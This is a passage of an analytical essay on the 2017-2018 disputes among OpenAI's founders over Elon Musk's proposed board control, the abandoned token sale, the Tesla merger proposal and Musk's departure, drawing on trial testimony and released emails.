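The difficulty is in how the board would get from seven to 16. Musk proposed that nobody could join or leave the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed:

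| Directors | Musk's share of the votes | Votes needed to add one more | Votes available without Musk's four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 50% | 7 | 4 |
| 9 | 44% | 8 | 5 |
| 12 | 33% | 11 | 8 |
| 16 | 25% | 15 | 12 |

Musk would lose his majority when an eighth director joined, and the others could outvote him once there was a ninth. But no one could join if more than one director dissented, so at least three of Musk's four appointees had to approve every new director. If they voted as he wished, he could keep the board at seven and retain his majority for as long as he liked.

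The rule gave the others some protection, because any two of them could stop Musk from adding his friends to the board or removing one of the three. It is reasonable for a board whose members start out as equals, but here it protected an arrangement in which Musk already had the majority.

### Why the others doubted that control would fade

Musk testified that he had wanted a majority that would shrink over time, according to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*. The draft table is consistent with this, since his 51.20% stake would have fallen below half if the company had issued new shares equal to 2.4% of the enlarged total and he had bought none. But his four seats came from his place in the first investment round, so he would have kept them even if later investors had reduced his stake to 10%.

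The plan also set no date for Musk to give up control. Brockman and Sutskever had asked for a binding limit of two to three years, but Musk said only that he expected things to "change quickly". Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman told the jury Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. If Altman is right, this refusal is the best reason to doubt Musk's assurances, because someone who meant to give up control in three years would lose little by putting it in writing.

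Musk might still have had a reason to refuse a three-year limit on his control. In July Sutskever had forecast that AGI was at least six years away, so the limit would have ended Musk's control before AGI arrived, as Brockman and Sutskever intended. Musk would have been funding a laboratory that other people would run at its most important stage.

At the trial, Altman described a "particularly hair-raising moment" when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died. According to Bloomberg, Altman recalled Musk answering that he hadn't thought about it much, but "maybe I should pass it to my children". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) gives the answer as maybe "control of OpenAI should pass to my children". OpenAI had already said in January 2026 that Musk "surprised us by talking about his children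 controlling AGI".

The remark matters because someone who expected to hold control for only a few years would have little reason to bequeath it. But it was an offhand answer to an unexpected question, recalled almost nine years later by the man Musk was suing. Brockman and Sutskever didn't use it in their letter of 20 September, although it would have been a more alarming example than the one they chose. They may have left it out from tact, or because it seemed less important at the time.

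Musk gave more ordinary reasons for wanting control. OpenAI says he told the others that he had "been burned" by lacking it in the past. He also invited them to ask people who had worked closely with him for references. One of these people pointed out that Musk's plans for Mars had begun as philanthropy and become a business.

Even so, they nearly agreed. On a call in September, Musk and Sutskever settled on a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit. Musk wanted the nonprofit to continue in some form and insisted that they "not lose moral high ground". Sutskever said all that remained was "the minor thing of actually doing it". Birchall registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. on 15 September. That month, Musk texted Zilis and others that there was "still no word from Sam Altman".

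### "Honest Thoughts"

On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a letter with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had been about to make their final commitment the day before when they realised they had made a mistake. They had kept quiet about several concerns because they were afraid of losing Musk and Altman as partners. They still wanted to work with Musk so much that they would give up shares and personal control and make themselves "easily firable", but they would not accept the structure.

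Their argument runs as follows:

1. OpenAI's goal is "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship".
2. Musk fears that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, and Brockman and Sutskever share the fear.
3. The proposed structure gives Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".
4. He says he doesn't want that, but he has shown during the talks that absolute control is extremely important to him.
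5. OpenAI can choose another structure in which nobody has such a path.
6. So it should not create one in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to.

The argument depends on what the structure would allow Musk to do, not on whether he was a bad man or a worse one than Hassabis. This makes it stronger than the founders' usual complaints about DeepMind, which relied on guesses about Hassabis's character. Musk had been warning about concentrated power since 2015, so he could hardly reject the principle that it was dangerous for anyone, not only Hassabis, to be able to take sole control of AGI.

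By this standard, Musk's position would have been more worrying than Hassabis's. Google owned the laboratory Hassabis ran and could in principle replace him, whereas replacing Musk would have required the consent of his own appointees.

The evidence for the fourth step was that Musk insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, though he said he hated the job. That doesn't show that he wanted to rule the world with AGI. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this step, because Brockman and Sutskever expected the temptation to grow. They feared that as the company made real progress, Musk would keep control "despite current intent to the contrary".

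Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI it would be "much more important than any individual". Sutskever's view of hardware supports their argument. If progress depends more on computers than on exceptional people, a scientist who threatens to resign has less bargaining power each year. But Musk's point had some merit. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, the employees' protest brought him back within five days, according to Bloomberg, even though the company was by then far larger than in 2017.

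The fifth step is the weakest, because Brockman and Sutskever didn't describe the other structure in their letter or say whether Musk would accept it. They also wrote that their chance of success was greatest with him. Suppose OpenAI had a 20% chance of beating Google with Musk and 10% without him, and that they saw no value in a victory for Google or in one that left Musk in control. Then accepting his terms would have been worthwhile if he was more likely than not to give up control later. If he was certain to keep it, they should have refused, however poor their chances were without him. They hoped to avoid the choice by keeping Musk and changing the structure.

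Brockman and Sutskever also wrote in the letter that they hadn't raised these concerns before, which is slightly misleading, because Zilis had passed on their main one to Musk in August and called it non-negotiable. They seem to have stopped insisting on it by mid-September. They admitted that they had been "ready to sweep the long-term AGI control questions under the rug" while Altman "stood his ground".

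### Doubts about Altman, and about themselves

Although they credited Altman with standing up to Musk, Brockman and Sutskever didn't fully trust him either. They wrote that they didn't understand his "cost function" (in machine learning, the quantity a system is trained to minimise), meaning that they couldn't tell what he wanted. He also wanted to be chief executive, and his stated reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his "political goals". They didn't explain in the letter which goals they meant.

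Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* treats the letter as evidence of concern about both Musk and Altman, which seems right but makes Altman's testimony at the trial harder to judge. He testified that they had founded OpenAI partly because AGI shouldn't be under one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are". His 2015 plan for a committee of five supports this account. But in September 2017 he was also competing with Musk for the top job, so he had reason to oppose Musk's control out of ambition as well as principle.

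In the last part of the letter, its writers confessed that they had let the idea of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They hadn't pressed Musk about control because they thought their shares were good enough, "so why worry?" They compared this attitude to that of AI experts who ignore safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

Brockman's diary supports the confession. During the talks he wrote, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" With an 11.01% share, he would reach that figure if the company were worth about $9.1 billion and he kept his whole share.

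They also said they had kept silent because thinking seriously about success had seemed "so hubristic". Yet Sutskever had written to Musk in July as if OpenAI might well succeed. For two years the founders had worried about who would control the result if DeepMind succeeded, but two of them were only now asking the same question about OpenAI.

### The case for Musk's terms

Musk had paid for most of OpenAI. PBS reports that he gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. Altman testified that he himself gave $3.75 million at the start and a multiple of that in shares to early employees. Musk told the jury that he "needed to make sure it would go in the right direction" and was "providing the vast majority of the capital". Few investors who put up most of the money for a risky company would accept the same say as people who put up very little.

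The others had contributed in ways other than donating money. Google had offered Sutskever $6 million a year, so by August 2017 he had turned down about $10 million, less whatever OpenAI had paid him. That justifies a larger stake than his cash would have bought, but not one equal to Musk's.

Musk had also set out how his share of the votes would fall from 57% to 25%, or four votes on a 16-person board. Someone bent on dictatorship would be unlikely to volunteer for that. Musk accepted that the board members the founders invited might one day outvote all four of them, and wrote that if everyone they had invited was against them, "we should probably lose". He added that boards of good, smart people almost never have a battle that a single vote decides.

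The rivalry with Google was another reason to oppose Sutskever's six-person board. Musk didn't make this argument in the published September emails, but it follows from his worry in December 2016 that OpenAI lacked urgency and wasn't on a path to catch up with DeepMind. The board could have split three against three over a chip purchase or a merger, and keeping Musk from controlling AGI would achieve little if the delay let Hassabis control it instead. If hardware was improving tenfold each year, as Sutskever believed, a laboratory that lost six months to such a deadlock would be working with chips about a third as fast as its competitor's.

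This is a good argument for letting one person decide quickly in the early years, which Brockman and Sutskever had been ready to allow in August, provided the arrangement ended on time. They had asked for the end date to be put in a contract, and this is a much weaker argument against doing that.

Musk blamed Altman for the breakdown. He testified that Altman had at first supported the proposal and then "convinced Greg and Ilya to go against" it. The letter partly supports this, since it describes Altman as the one who held out. But it would be strange for Altman to have inspired a letter questioning whether he cares about AGI. Musk also testified that he didn't recall discussing who would be chief executive, although the letter describes his reasons for wanting the title.

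### "Discussions are over"

Musk replied within ten minutes. "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw", he wrote. He told them they could do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he said, he was a fool giving them free money to create a startup. Less than an hour later he added that he wasn't giving them an ultimatum to accept his terms, which were no longer on offer.

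Musk complained about loyalty and didn't respond to the argument about dictatorship. His complaint had some basis, since Brockman and Sutskever had just admitted to hiding their real views during the talks. He also threatened to stop funding OpenAI, but he had already been withholding his quarterly donation since August.

Altman's whole reply, the next morning, was "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" He did not answer the questions about his motives in the published thread. On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, that he had found their messages inconsistent and "childish at times", and that he was taking ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them. At the trial, though, Altman said that in the talks over shares he had "really wanted to stand up for Greg and Ilya". Both accounts could be true, since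 he may have defended their stakes in August before resenting their letter in September.

Sutskever was milder in his testimony than in his letter. He said he had admired Musk as an entrepreneur, but that the push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", Ortutay and O'Brien report. He also said that Musk had negotiated no special promises when he funded the nonprofit, which helped OpenAI's defence. Sutskever had reasons to favour either side. He owned OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion, but he had fallen out with Altman and Brockman, and in 2023 he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

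With the company abandoned, the founders had to find the money elsewhere. Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Altman said that "Holden", who disliked the move to a for-profit, might give more if OpenAI dropped it, and suggested a figure of $100 million. Transformer takes "Holden" to be Holden Karnofsky, a member of OpenAI's board, whose foundation, Open Philanthropy, had given OpenAI $30 million earlier in 2017.

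Musk still wanted the commitment he had demanded. In early October, according to OpenAI, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that he was asking for two more seats on the nonprofit's board, a promise that they would stay for some time, and an agreement not to recruit the nonprofit's staff. They considered the terms but never accepted them, partly because they would have been bound while Musk remained free to start a competitor. They had some reason to worry, since that same month Musk told Ben Rapoport, a co-founder of Neuralink, that he had no problem with Rapoport hiring people directly from OpenAI.

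## January 2018: "certain failure" and the Tesla proposal

That autumn, according to OpenAI, Musk told the others it was a happy accident that the for-profit hadn't gone ahead, because it could never have raised enough money. He also began trying to persuade them to merge OpenAI into Tesla, with a budget of a billion dollars straight away and exponential increases after that.

Brockman's notes of 6 November 2017 record how the other three reacted. Altman didn't mind if Musk ran a separate AI effort inside Tesla. Sutskever didn't want Tesla to be their only strategy. Brockman listed their options in order of preference: a company with "appropriate control structure", a nonprofit with a lot of funding, and quitting to do their own thing. Tesla wasn't on the list, and he wrote elsewhere in the entry that "we prefer the non-profit to tesla".

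They told Musk that they would eventually need $10 billion. According to Brockman's notes, Musk answered that donors who saw that figure would "run to the hills", but that he could raise a billion for Tesla in a week. He still encouraged them to try.

### The token sale

One way to raise $10 billion without rich donors was to sell a cryptocurrency. In an initial coin offering (ICO), a project sells digital tokens to the public (Kubinec, 2026, *Elon Musk likes Bitcoin*). Speculators had put a lot of money into ICOs in 2017, and many of the projects collapsed soon afterwards. Zilis later described OpenAI's version to Musk as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", so the tokens were apparently a claim on computing power that OpenAI didn't have yet.

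OpenAI was hoping to raise almost forty times as much as Filecoin, which had raised about $257 million in one of the largest token sales completed by then.

OpenAI says that in mid-January 2018 Musk agreed to the sale, which would have involved a for-profit subsidiary, and told the others they had solved the long-term funding problem. This matters for the lawsuit because if Musk approved a for-profit subsidiary in 2018, he can't easily complain that OpenAI later created one. But the published emails don't confirm that he agreed. On 21 January Altman warned Musk that some of the safety team had "a lot of concerns about the ICO", and said he wanted to consult the whole staff in confidence. Musk replied "Absolutely", but he may only have been agreeing to the consultation. Ten days later he wrote that he had "considered the ICO approach and will not support it", which suggests that he had been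 undecided until then.

Musk gave the loss of credibility as his reason and added, "If something seems too good to be true, it is." Brockman replied that the others had been coming to the same view. When a lawyer brought up the plan at the trial, Musk told the jury that some cryptocurrencies had merit "but most of them are scams".

### The chart and the verdict

At 1:20 p.m. on 31 January, Karpathy sent Musk an email with the subject line "Top AI institutions today". The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which he called the top conference for deep learning, had just announced its accepted papers, and someone had plotted the submissions by institution. "Google is dominating with 83 paper submissions", he wrote. Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had 20 to 30 each. He called the count "an imperfect measure", because some companies might not prioritize publishing,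 but thought it was indicative.

Musk forwarded the chart to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman 42 minutes later. "OpenAI is on a path of certain failure relative to Google", he wrote, adding that without "immediate and dramatic action", everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". He thought the only options were a major expansion of OpenAI, a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, or perhaps both at once. Expanding OpenAI would require far more donations and "highly credible people" on its board, which he called very weak.

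He also threatened to leave. He wrote that he respected their abilities but was unhappy with how they had managed things. If they fixed the problems, he would do much more; otherwise his involvement would "drop to near zero" and he would say so in public.

OpenAI's timeline of the dispute summarises this as Musk saying that OpenAI would certainly fail "unless we merged into Tesla". This summary combines two emails. On the afternoon of 31 January, expanding OpenAI was still one of Musk's two paths, and he did not drop it until the next morning.

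Musk probably already held these views, and the chart was just the occasion for writing them down. He had told Neuralink colleagues in December 2016 that OpenAI wasn't on a path to catch up, and he had been promoting Tesla since the autumn. Forty-two minutes also seems too short a time to have reached all these conclusions from a chart.

### What a count of papers can measure

Google was far ahead of any other single institution, but its 83 papers were less than 9% of the submissions. *An early overview of ICLR2018 (part 3)*, by prlz77, lists 935 submissions, of which the conference accepted 337. (Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2018 Venue Overview* lists 1,013, including withdrawn papers.)

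The number also depends on how one counts. prlz77 found Google researchers on 121 submissions. Karpathy's lower figure almost certainly comes from splitting the credit for each paper. A Chinese account of the conference, 新智元's *【一文打尽 ICLR 2018】9大演讲,DeepMind、谷歌最新干货抢鲜看* (2018), describes a tabulation in which an institution with one of a paper's three authors gets a third of a paper. In that tabulation, Google has 46.1 accepted papers and an acceptance rate of 56%, which implies about 82 submissions. The same calculation gives Berkeley and Stanford 28 or 29 each. These figures closely match Karpathy's email.

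DeepMind is not among the top ten institutions in that tabulation, although DeepMind (2018) lists 21 accepted papers. Stanford came third with 10.4, so DeepMind should have been near the top even after sharing credit with outside co-authors. The tabulation probably counted its papers as Google's, which would make the chart evidence about Google as a whole, and mostly about its staff in California. Musk's email that afternoon doesn't mention DeepMind either, though Field summarises it as being about "Google Deepmind's advancement".

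Later that day Karpathy told Musk that Google's groups "own about a third of all research". The conference's results don't support a share that large. *Google at ICLR 2018* (Dean, 2018) lists 50 accepted conference papers with a Google author. Adding DeepMind's 21 and subtracting one on both lists gives 70, or 21% of accepted papers. This counts a paper as Google's even if only one of its authors worked there.

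The trend was also less alarming than the figures for a single year. By prlz77's count, Google researchers appeared on 97 of 430 submissions in 2017 and 121 of 935 in 2018. If he counted both years in the same way, Google's share fell from 23% to 13%, because submissions from everyone else grew faster. One would expect Google's share to rise if the rest of the field was on its way to irrelevance.

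Still, other people read the numbers as Karpathy did. That week, the investor Steve Jurvetson posted a tabulation of the same conference in *A Power Law in AI Progress* (2018) and commented "Google dominates". The conference accepted 56% of Google's submissions, against 36% overall, so Google's share did not come only from submitting many weak papers.

The count gives an important paper the same weight as a minor one. Nvidia's paper on generating realistic images, which Brockman cited that evening as a breakthrough, counts as a single submission. Its reviewers gave it scores of 8, 1 and 8, and the 1 was a complaint about anonymity. Sutskever co-wrote one of the three papers that won the conference's top award, and Google's researchers wrote another, so OpenAI was about level with Google on that very small sample. The chart omits the two laboratories' best-known recent systems, because DeepMind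 had released its AlphaZero paper elsewhere and OpenAI hadn't written one about its Dota program.

A count of papers mainly measures how many researchers an institution employs and how much it encourages them to publish. The founders would have known without the chart that Google was bigger than OpenAI. Google sent more than 130 researchers to the conference, over twice the number of people who worked at OpenAI in July 2017.

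### Brockman's reply

Brockman answered at 10:56 that night. He agreed that OpenAI had to "change trajectory" and said, without mentioning Tesla, that the best future would come from a major expansion of OpenAI.

He thought OpenAI could raise the money, because he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that AGI might arrive within ten years, and those people had an appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Altman was working on a way of raising money without a public sale. Over the next three years, he thought, OpenAI would need its own AI chips, a huge data centre and the best software team. He planned to increase the staff from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 100 at the end of 2018, 300 a year later and 900 by the end of 2020. The previous July, Sutskever had planned on only 200 by January 2020.

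In this plan, Brockman conceded more to Musk than his tone suggests. At the $300,000 that OpenAI was offering a typical recruit in 2016, 900 people would cost $270 million a year, not counting chips. Brockman also admitted that OpenAI was losing people, "but pretty much only" over pay. So he agreed with Musk that OpenAI needed to spend on Google's scale, but thought it could find the money on its own.

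He then asked Musk to rate the past two years "relative to resources" and offered his own rating. He named AlphaZero and the one-on-one Dota program as the two major demonstrations of working systems in five years, a comparison that flattered OpenAI. Brockman also listed eight breakthroughs that specialists admired, and noted for several of them where the researcher had since gone:

| Breakthrough | Where the work was done | Where Brockman placed the researcher in 2018 |
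|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN (image generation) | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Unsupervised translation | Facebook | Facebook |
| WaveNet (speech) | DeepMind | DeepMind |
| Atari-playing program | DeepMind | DeepMind |
| Machine translation | Google | OpenAI (Sutskever) |
| Generative adversarial network | Graduate school | Google (Goodfellow) |
| Variational autoencoder | Graduate school | OpenAI (Diederik Kingma) |
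| AlexNet (image recognition) | Graduate school | OpenAI (Sutskever) |

He concluded, "We benchmark well on this axis". OpenAI has three of the eight breakthroughs and DeepMind two if each is credited to the researcher's current employer, but OpenAI has none and DeepMind still has two if each is credited to the place where the work was done. The list supports his claim that OpenAI had "the most talent dense team in the field", but it is poor evidence that those people were achieving more at OpenAI than they had before.

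About the chart, he wrote that OpenAI didn't encourage people to write papers, but that he expected it to have the most accepted papers per person who submitted any. He gave no figures, and the ratio leaves out everyone at OpenAI who submitted nothing, so a laboratory where a few people had many papers accepted and everyone else submitted none would score highly.

### The "moral high ground"

Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety, give governments unbiased advice, and keep other labs "honest and open" by example.

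He wrote that OpenAI wanted to build safe AGI but was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". He called this a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan that living under communism was better than dying in a nuclear war. In other words, if the race became so close that OpenAI could win only by abandoning safety, it should let Google win.

Brockman was saying that OpenAI considered a rival's victory less bad than a disaster, which means an enmity below 1 in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues. The model suggests that this attitude makes everyone safer, but only if OpenAI kept to it when it was losing, and a private email to a donor is a weak guarantee that it would. Brockman also believed that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. A team that thinks only it knows how to build AGI safely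 can easily come to see a rival's victory as a disaster.

The promise about the nonprofit is more doubtful. In his notes of 6 November, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning the company, and that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Less than three months later, he was promising to "try our best to remain a non-profit". That isn't quite a lie, but it gave Musk a more reassuring picture than the notes do. OpenAI says that the preference for a b-corp was no secret from Musk and his staff.

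### Did Hassabis create the Partnership on AI to upstage OpenAI?

In the same letter, Brockman suggested six new board members. One was the head of the Partnership on AI, an organisation where companies and charities discuss the responsible use of AI. Brockman added that the Partnership was "originally created by Demis to steal OpenAI's thunder". OpenAI blacked out the names and this remark, but the remark is legible in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

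The Partnership's history fits the accusation only loosely. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it together in September 2016, nine months after OpenAI's launch. DeepMind was prominent in it, but DeepMind's representative was Mustafa Suleyman, who was interim co-chair with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Hassabis may have pushed for it behind the scenes, but the four other large companies had no obvious reason to help him upstage a laboratory of about fifty people. They had a simpler motive, which was that the public was starting to worry about AI.

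OpenAI also shared in any attention the Partnership attracted. In January 2017 the Partnership appointed Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, to its board. Brockman thought that the Partnership's head would bring OpenAI "a lot of outside credibility", which would be odd to expect from a publicity stunt. He gave no evidence about Hassabis's motive, and he was writing to the person most likely to welcome the remark.

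### Karpathy's argument about money

At 2:07 that afternoon, five minutes after declaring that OpenAI was certain to fail, Musk had forwarded his message to Karpathy and asked, "What do you think makes sense?" Karpathy replied just before midnight. He doesn't refer to Brockman's letter, which was an hour old and hadn't been addressed to him. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. Leading AI research is expensive. DeepMind spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, and might now be spending $500 million a year.
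2. Google's parent company, Alphabet, can easily afford it, with a profit of about $20 billion in 2016.
3. Computing power is necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient". Progress comes mainly from computers, data and infrastructure, and the core algorithms have hardly changed since the 1990s.
4. Anyone can copy a published algorithm almost immediately, but it achieves little without scale.
5. OpenAI is "burning cash" and can't raise enough to compete seriously with Google.
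6. So by publishing its research, OpenAI may be making things worse and helping Google "for free".

Karpathy estimated DeepMind's budget at $250 million, only 2.5% of Alphabet's profit, so Google could have multiplied it several times without much difficulty. He gave no source for the figure, although DeepMind, as a British company, had to file public accounts.

He went further than Sutskever, who had still thought in July that several key ideas were missing. If computing power might be enough, then OpenAI's talented team, which was Brockman's main argument, wasn't much of an advantage.

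But the third and sixth steps are in tension. If new algorithms make little difference to what a given number of chips can do, OpenAI gives Google little by publishing them. OpenAI also used Google's ideas. Google's researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind modern chatbots, in June 2017, and OpenAI was using it within a year. Karpathy could reply that the company with the most computers gains the most from any exchange of ideas, which is probably true. In that case, OpenAI could have stopped helping Google by publishing less, as Sutskever had already proposed doing later, but Karpathy didn't discuss this option.

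Money was also less of a short-term constraint than he thought. Brockman had noted in November that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". The problem was how to raise the billions it would need later.

### Why Tesla

Karpathy considered turning OpenAI into a company. He thought it would attract plenty of investment with its current team, but that building a product from scratch would distract the researchers and take a long time. He also thought the company might never reach Google's scale, and that investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions".

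He wrote that "the most promising option" was for OpenAI to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". He compared the plan to a rocket. Tesla had already built the first stage, a supply chain for the Model 3 and a fleet of cars with computers and internet connections. The second stage would be a fully self-driving car, which OpenAI's researchers could help finish in two or three years. Tesla would then sell enough vehicles to raise its market value to "high O(~100K)", presumably in millions of dollars, or hundreds of billions, and the money would pay for AI research. He thought Apple or Amazon would be a bad match because of "incompatible company DNA". He didn't mention Microsoft, which later supplied most of the money. He couldn't see anything else that might provide capital on Google's scale within a decade.

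Tesla was an unusual choice of cash cow because it lost about $2 billion in 2017. Its high market value wasn't revenue, though it would have let Tesla raise cash by selling shares. Most of Karpathy's objections to a product company also apply to Tesla. OpenAI's researchers would have spent years on cars and answered to shareholders, which Brockman and Sutskever had disliked in September about buying Cerebras through Tesla. Tesla's real advantage was its existing factories and customers.

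Musk forwarded the letter to Sutskever and Brockman at 3:52 a.m. on 1 February. He wrote that Karpathy was "exactly right" and that Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google". He added that even Tesla's chance of becoming a "counterweight" was small, but not zero.

Musk was right that the chance of success was small. The plan required OpenAI to help solve self-driving, Tesla to grow enormously as a result, and the combined company then to catch up with Google. If each step had a 50% chance once the previous one had succeeded, the whole plan had a one-in-eight chance. The aim was also more modest than in 2015, when Altman wanted somebody other than Google to build AGI first. Musk now hoped only for a company strong enough that Google wouldn't be alone.

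The argument for Tesla was that a small chance is better than none, so it depended on OpenAI's chance really being zero. If OpenAI had even a few per cent chance on its own, the others had to consider what they would give up by joining Tesla. In September they had rejected a company in which Musk's share of the votes was supposed to fall to a quarter, and at Tesla he would have been their boss.

### Papers, demonstrations and money

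| Assessment | Measure | Google or DeepMind | OpenAI | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, from Karpathy's chart | Papers submitted to one conference | Google, 83 | Not given | Certain failure on the present path |
| Brockman | Major working systems in five years | DeepMind, 1 | 1 | Doing well for its resources, so expand it |
| Karpathy's letter | Money | DeepMind, perhaps $500 million a year | "Burning cash" | Join Tesla |

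Brockman and Karpathy don't really contradict each other, because demonstrations show what a laboratory has done so far, while money indicates what it will be able to try next. OpenAI could have been keeping up with DeepMind in January 2018 and still have been bound to fall behind once experiments cost a hundred times more. Musk's verdict was about the future, so Karpathy's argument about money was much more relevant to it than the chart was, but Musk gave his verdict ten hours before he had Karpathy's letter.

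Karpathy's letter isn't an independent second opinion, because Musk was his employer and had shared his own view before asking for Karpathy's. Karpathy introduced the Tesla idea with the words "as I mentioned earlier", so they had evidently discussed it before. He also had a professional interest in the idea, because he ran Tesla's computer-vision team, whose hardest problem OpenAI's researchers would help solve. OpenAI says Musk had already asked in early 2017 for a team to help fix Tesla's self-driving software, and that Sutskever, Brockman, Karpathy and a colleague, Scott Gray, devoted significant time to it.

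Musk was Tesla's chief executive and largest shareholder. Eight days before the exchange, Tesla had announced a pay plan that would give him more shares as the company's market value rose in steps from $100 billion to $650 billion, if it also met targets for sales or profit. Tesla was then worth about $60 billion. Raising its value to hundreds of billions, as Karpathy proposed, would have made Musk much richer, whether or not the AI research ever rivaled Google's.

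The argument about money could still be right. Brockman also had interests, since he helped run OpenAI and had hoped to become a billionaire from it. His own hiring plan assumed that Karpathy was right about the cost. The others could accept every figure in Karpathy's letter and still look for money elsewhere. According to OpenAI, its team did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk left the board within three weeks.

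## February to December 2018: Musk's exit, the Charter and the estimate of zero

On 20 February 2018 Musk held a farewell meeting with OpenAI's staff. According to OpenAI, he told them to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year. He said he would do advanced AI research at Tesla, which he believed was the only company that could obtain that much money. *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group* (Huddleston, 2018) reported OpenAI's public explanation, a blog post saying that Musk was leaving to avoid conflicts with his AI work at Tesla.

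The blog post was accurate but incomplete. Musk was about to compete with OpenAI for researchers, which was a conflict, but the post did not disclose that he had given up on OpenAI as a rival to Google. OpenAI revealed that in March 2024, when it wrote that Musk had left saying there had to be "a relevant competitor to Google/DeepMind" and that he would create it himself.

According to Lopatto and Lawler, Brockman testified that Musk gave OpenAI a "zero percent chance" and said Tesla's work on AGI would be secret because "the shareholders wouldn't like it". Musk probably said this around the time he left OpenAI, since he was explaining his plans for Tesla. In 2015 he had accused DeepMind of wanting to keep the most powerful technology for itself. An AGI project that Musk ran at Tesla and kept secret even from its shareholders would be open to the same accusation.

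On 25 March, in an update in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Zilis told Musk that he was "still technically on the board". She drafted a one-line resignation for him to send to Altman, effective from 20 February.

### "Close and friendly"

Musk and Zilis texted on 16 February about what would happen next, apparently just after he told Altman, Brockman and Sutskever on a video call that he was leaving. Zilis asked whether she should stay "close and friendly" to OpenAI "to keep info flowing" or begin to distance herself, because the "trust game is about to get tricky". In October 2025, a federal judge unsealed texts between them about his departure, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI board member Zilis releases chats with Musk* (2025).

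Musk answered "Close and friendly", but said he was going to try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. He expected more to follow without active recruiting. Zilis wrote that Sutskever was "visibly devastated" after the call and that Musk had some chance of recruiting him, according to Field. Musk saw "little chance of OpenAI being a serious force" if he focused on AI at Tesla.

In 2015 Musk had told OpenAI's staff that a company's output was the vector sum of its people. By that reasoning, taking some of OpenAI's best researchers to Tesla would weaken it against DeepMind and help his prediction come true. The plan makes sense only if he thought OpenAI had no chance anyway, or that the same people would achieve more at Tesla.

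At the trial, Zilis explained her question about information by saying that Musk and OpenAI were "going through this weird half-breakup". Some of what she passed on was not secret. Altman copied her on emails to Musk, and her update of 23 April reports a conversation with Altman about financing. OpenAI is much less likely to have known that she and Musk had been discussing whom to hire away.

She also considered joining OpenAI's board. Altman was willing, but worried that others would see "a burned bridge" if a conflict of interest later forced her to leave. She proposed to Musk that she remain "an ambiguous advisor" for now. Digitpatrox calls her a board member in 2018, but she didn't join the board until 2020.

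### "Slow Demis down"

In the same February texts, Zilis wrote that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down. She called this the only "net good action" she could see and said it was not negotiable. She told Musk that he underestimated his ability to influence Hassabis "directly or otherwise slow him down". Musk doubted that he could do so "in a meaningful way", and they left the rest of the discussion for a phone call.

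PC Gamer compares Zilis's message to something a mob boss might say, but she didn't name a method, and one of her other ideas was fairly harmless. *Musk’s biggest loyalist became his biggest liability* (Lopatto, 2026) quotes an email in which she suggested ways for Musk to pursue AGI, several of them at Tesla. One was to "find a way to get Demis". She thought Hassabis was a fan of Musk and "just amoral", not immoral, so spending time with Musk might "force him to think about humanity more". Lopatto gives no date for this email but describes it alongside Musk's Tesla plans of November 2017. If Zilis still had something like it in mind in February, slowing Hassabis down could have meant befriending or hiring him, though the words "or otherwise" leave room for other methods.

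Her strategy differed from the one on which the founders had started OpenAI. Altman had argued in 2015 that nobody could stop AI, so somebody better should build it before Google did. Her plan to delay the leader would instead give everyone else time to catch up and work on safety, without adding another competitor. But a delay helps only if the next laboratory is slower or more trustworthy. By Sutskever's estimates of July 2017, Google Brain had 20 times as many GPUs as DeepMind had rented for AlphaGo, and slowing Hassabis would not have slowed Brain.

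In July 2018 Zilis passed on a rumor to Musk that some of Hassabis's colleagues talked by private message on Twitter because they didn't trust him not to spy on their email and chats. According to the rumor, part of "the inner group" also met in a London coffee shop, without phones, to talk away from him. Zilis had heard this "from both Altman and another friend".

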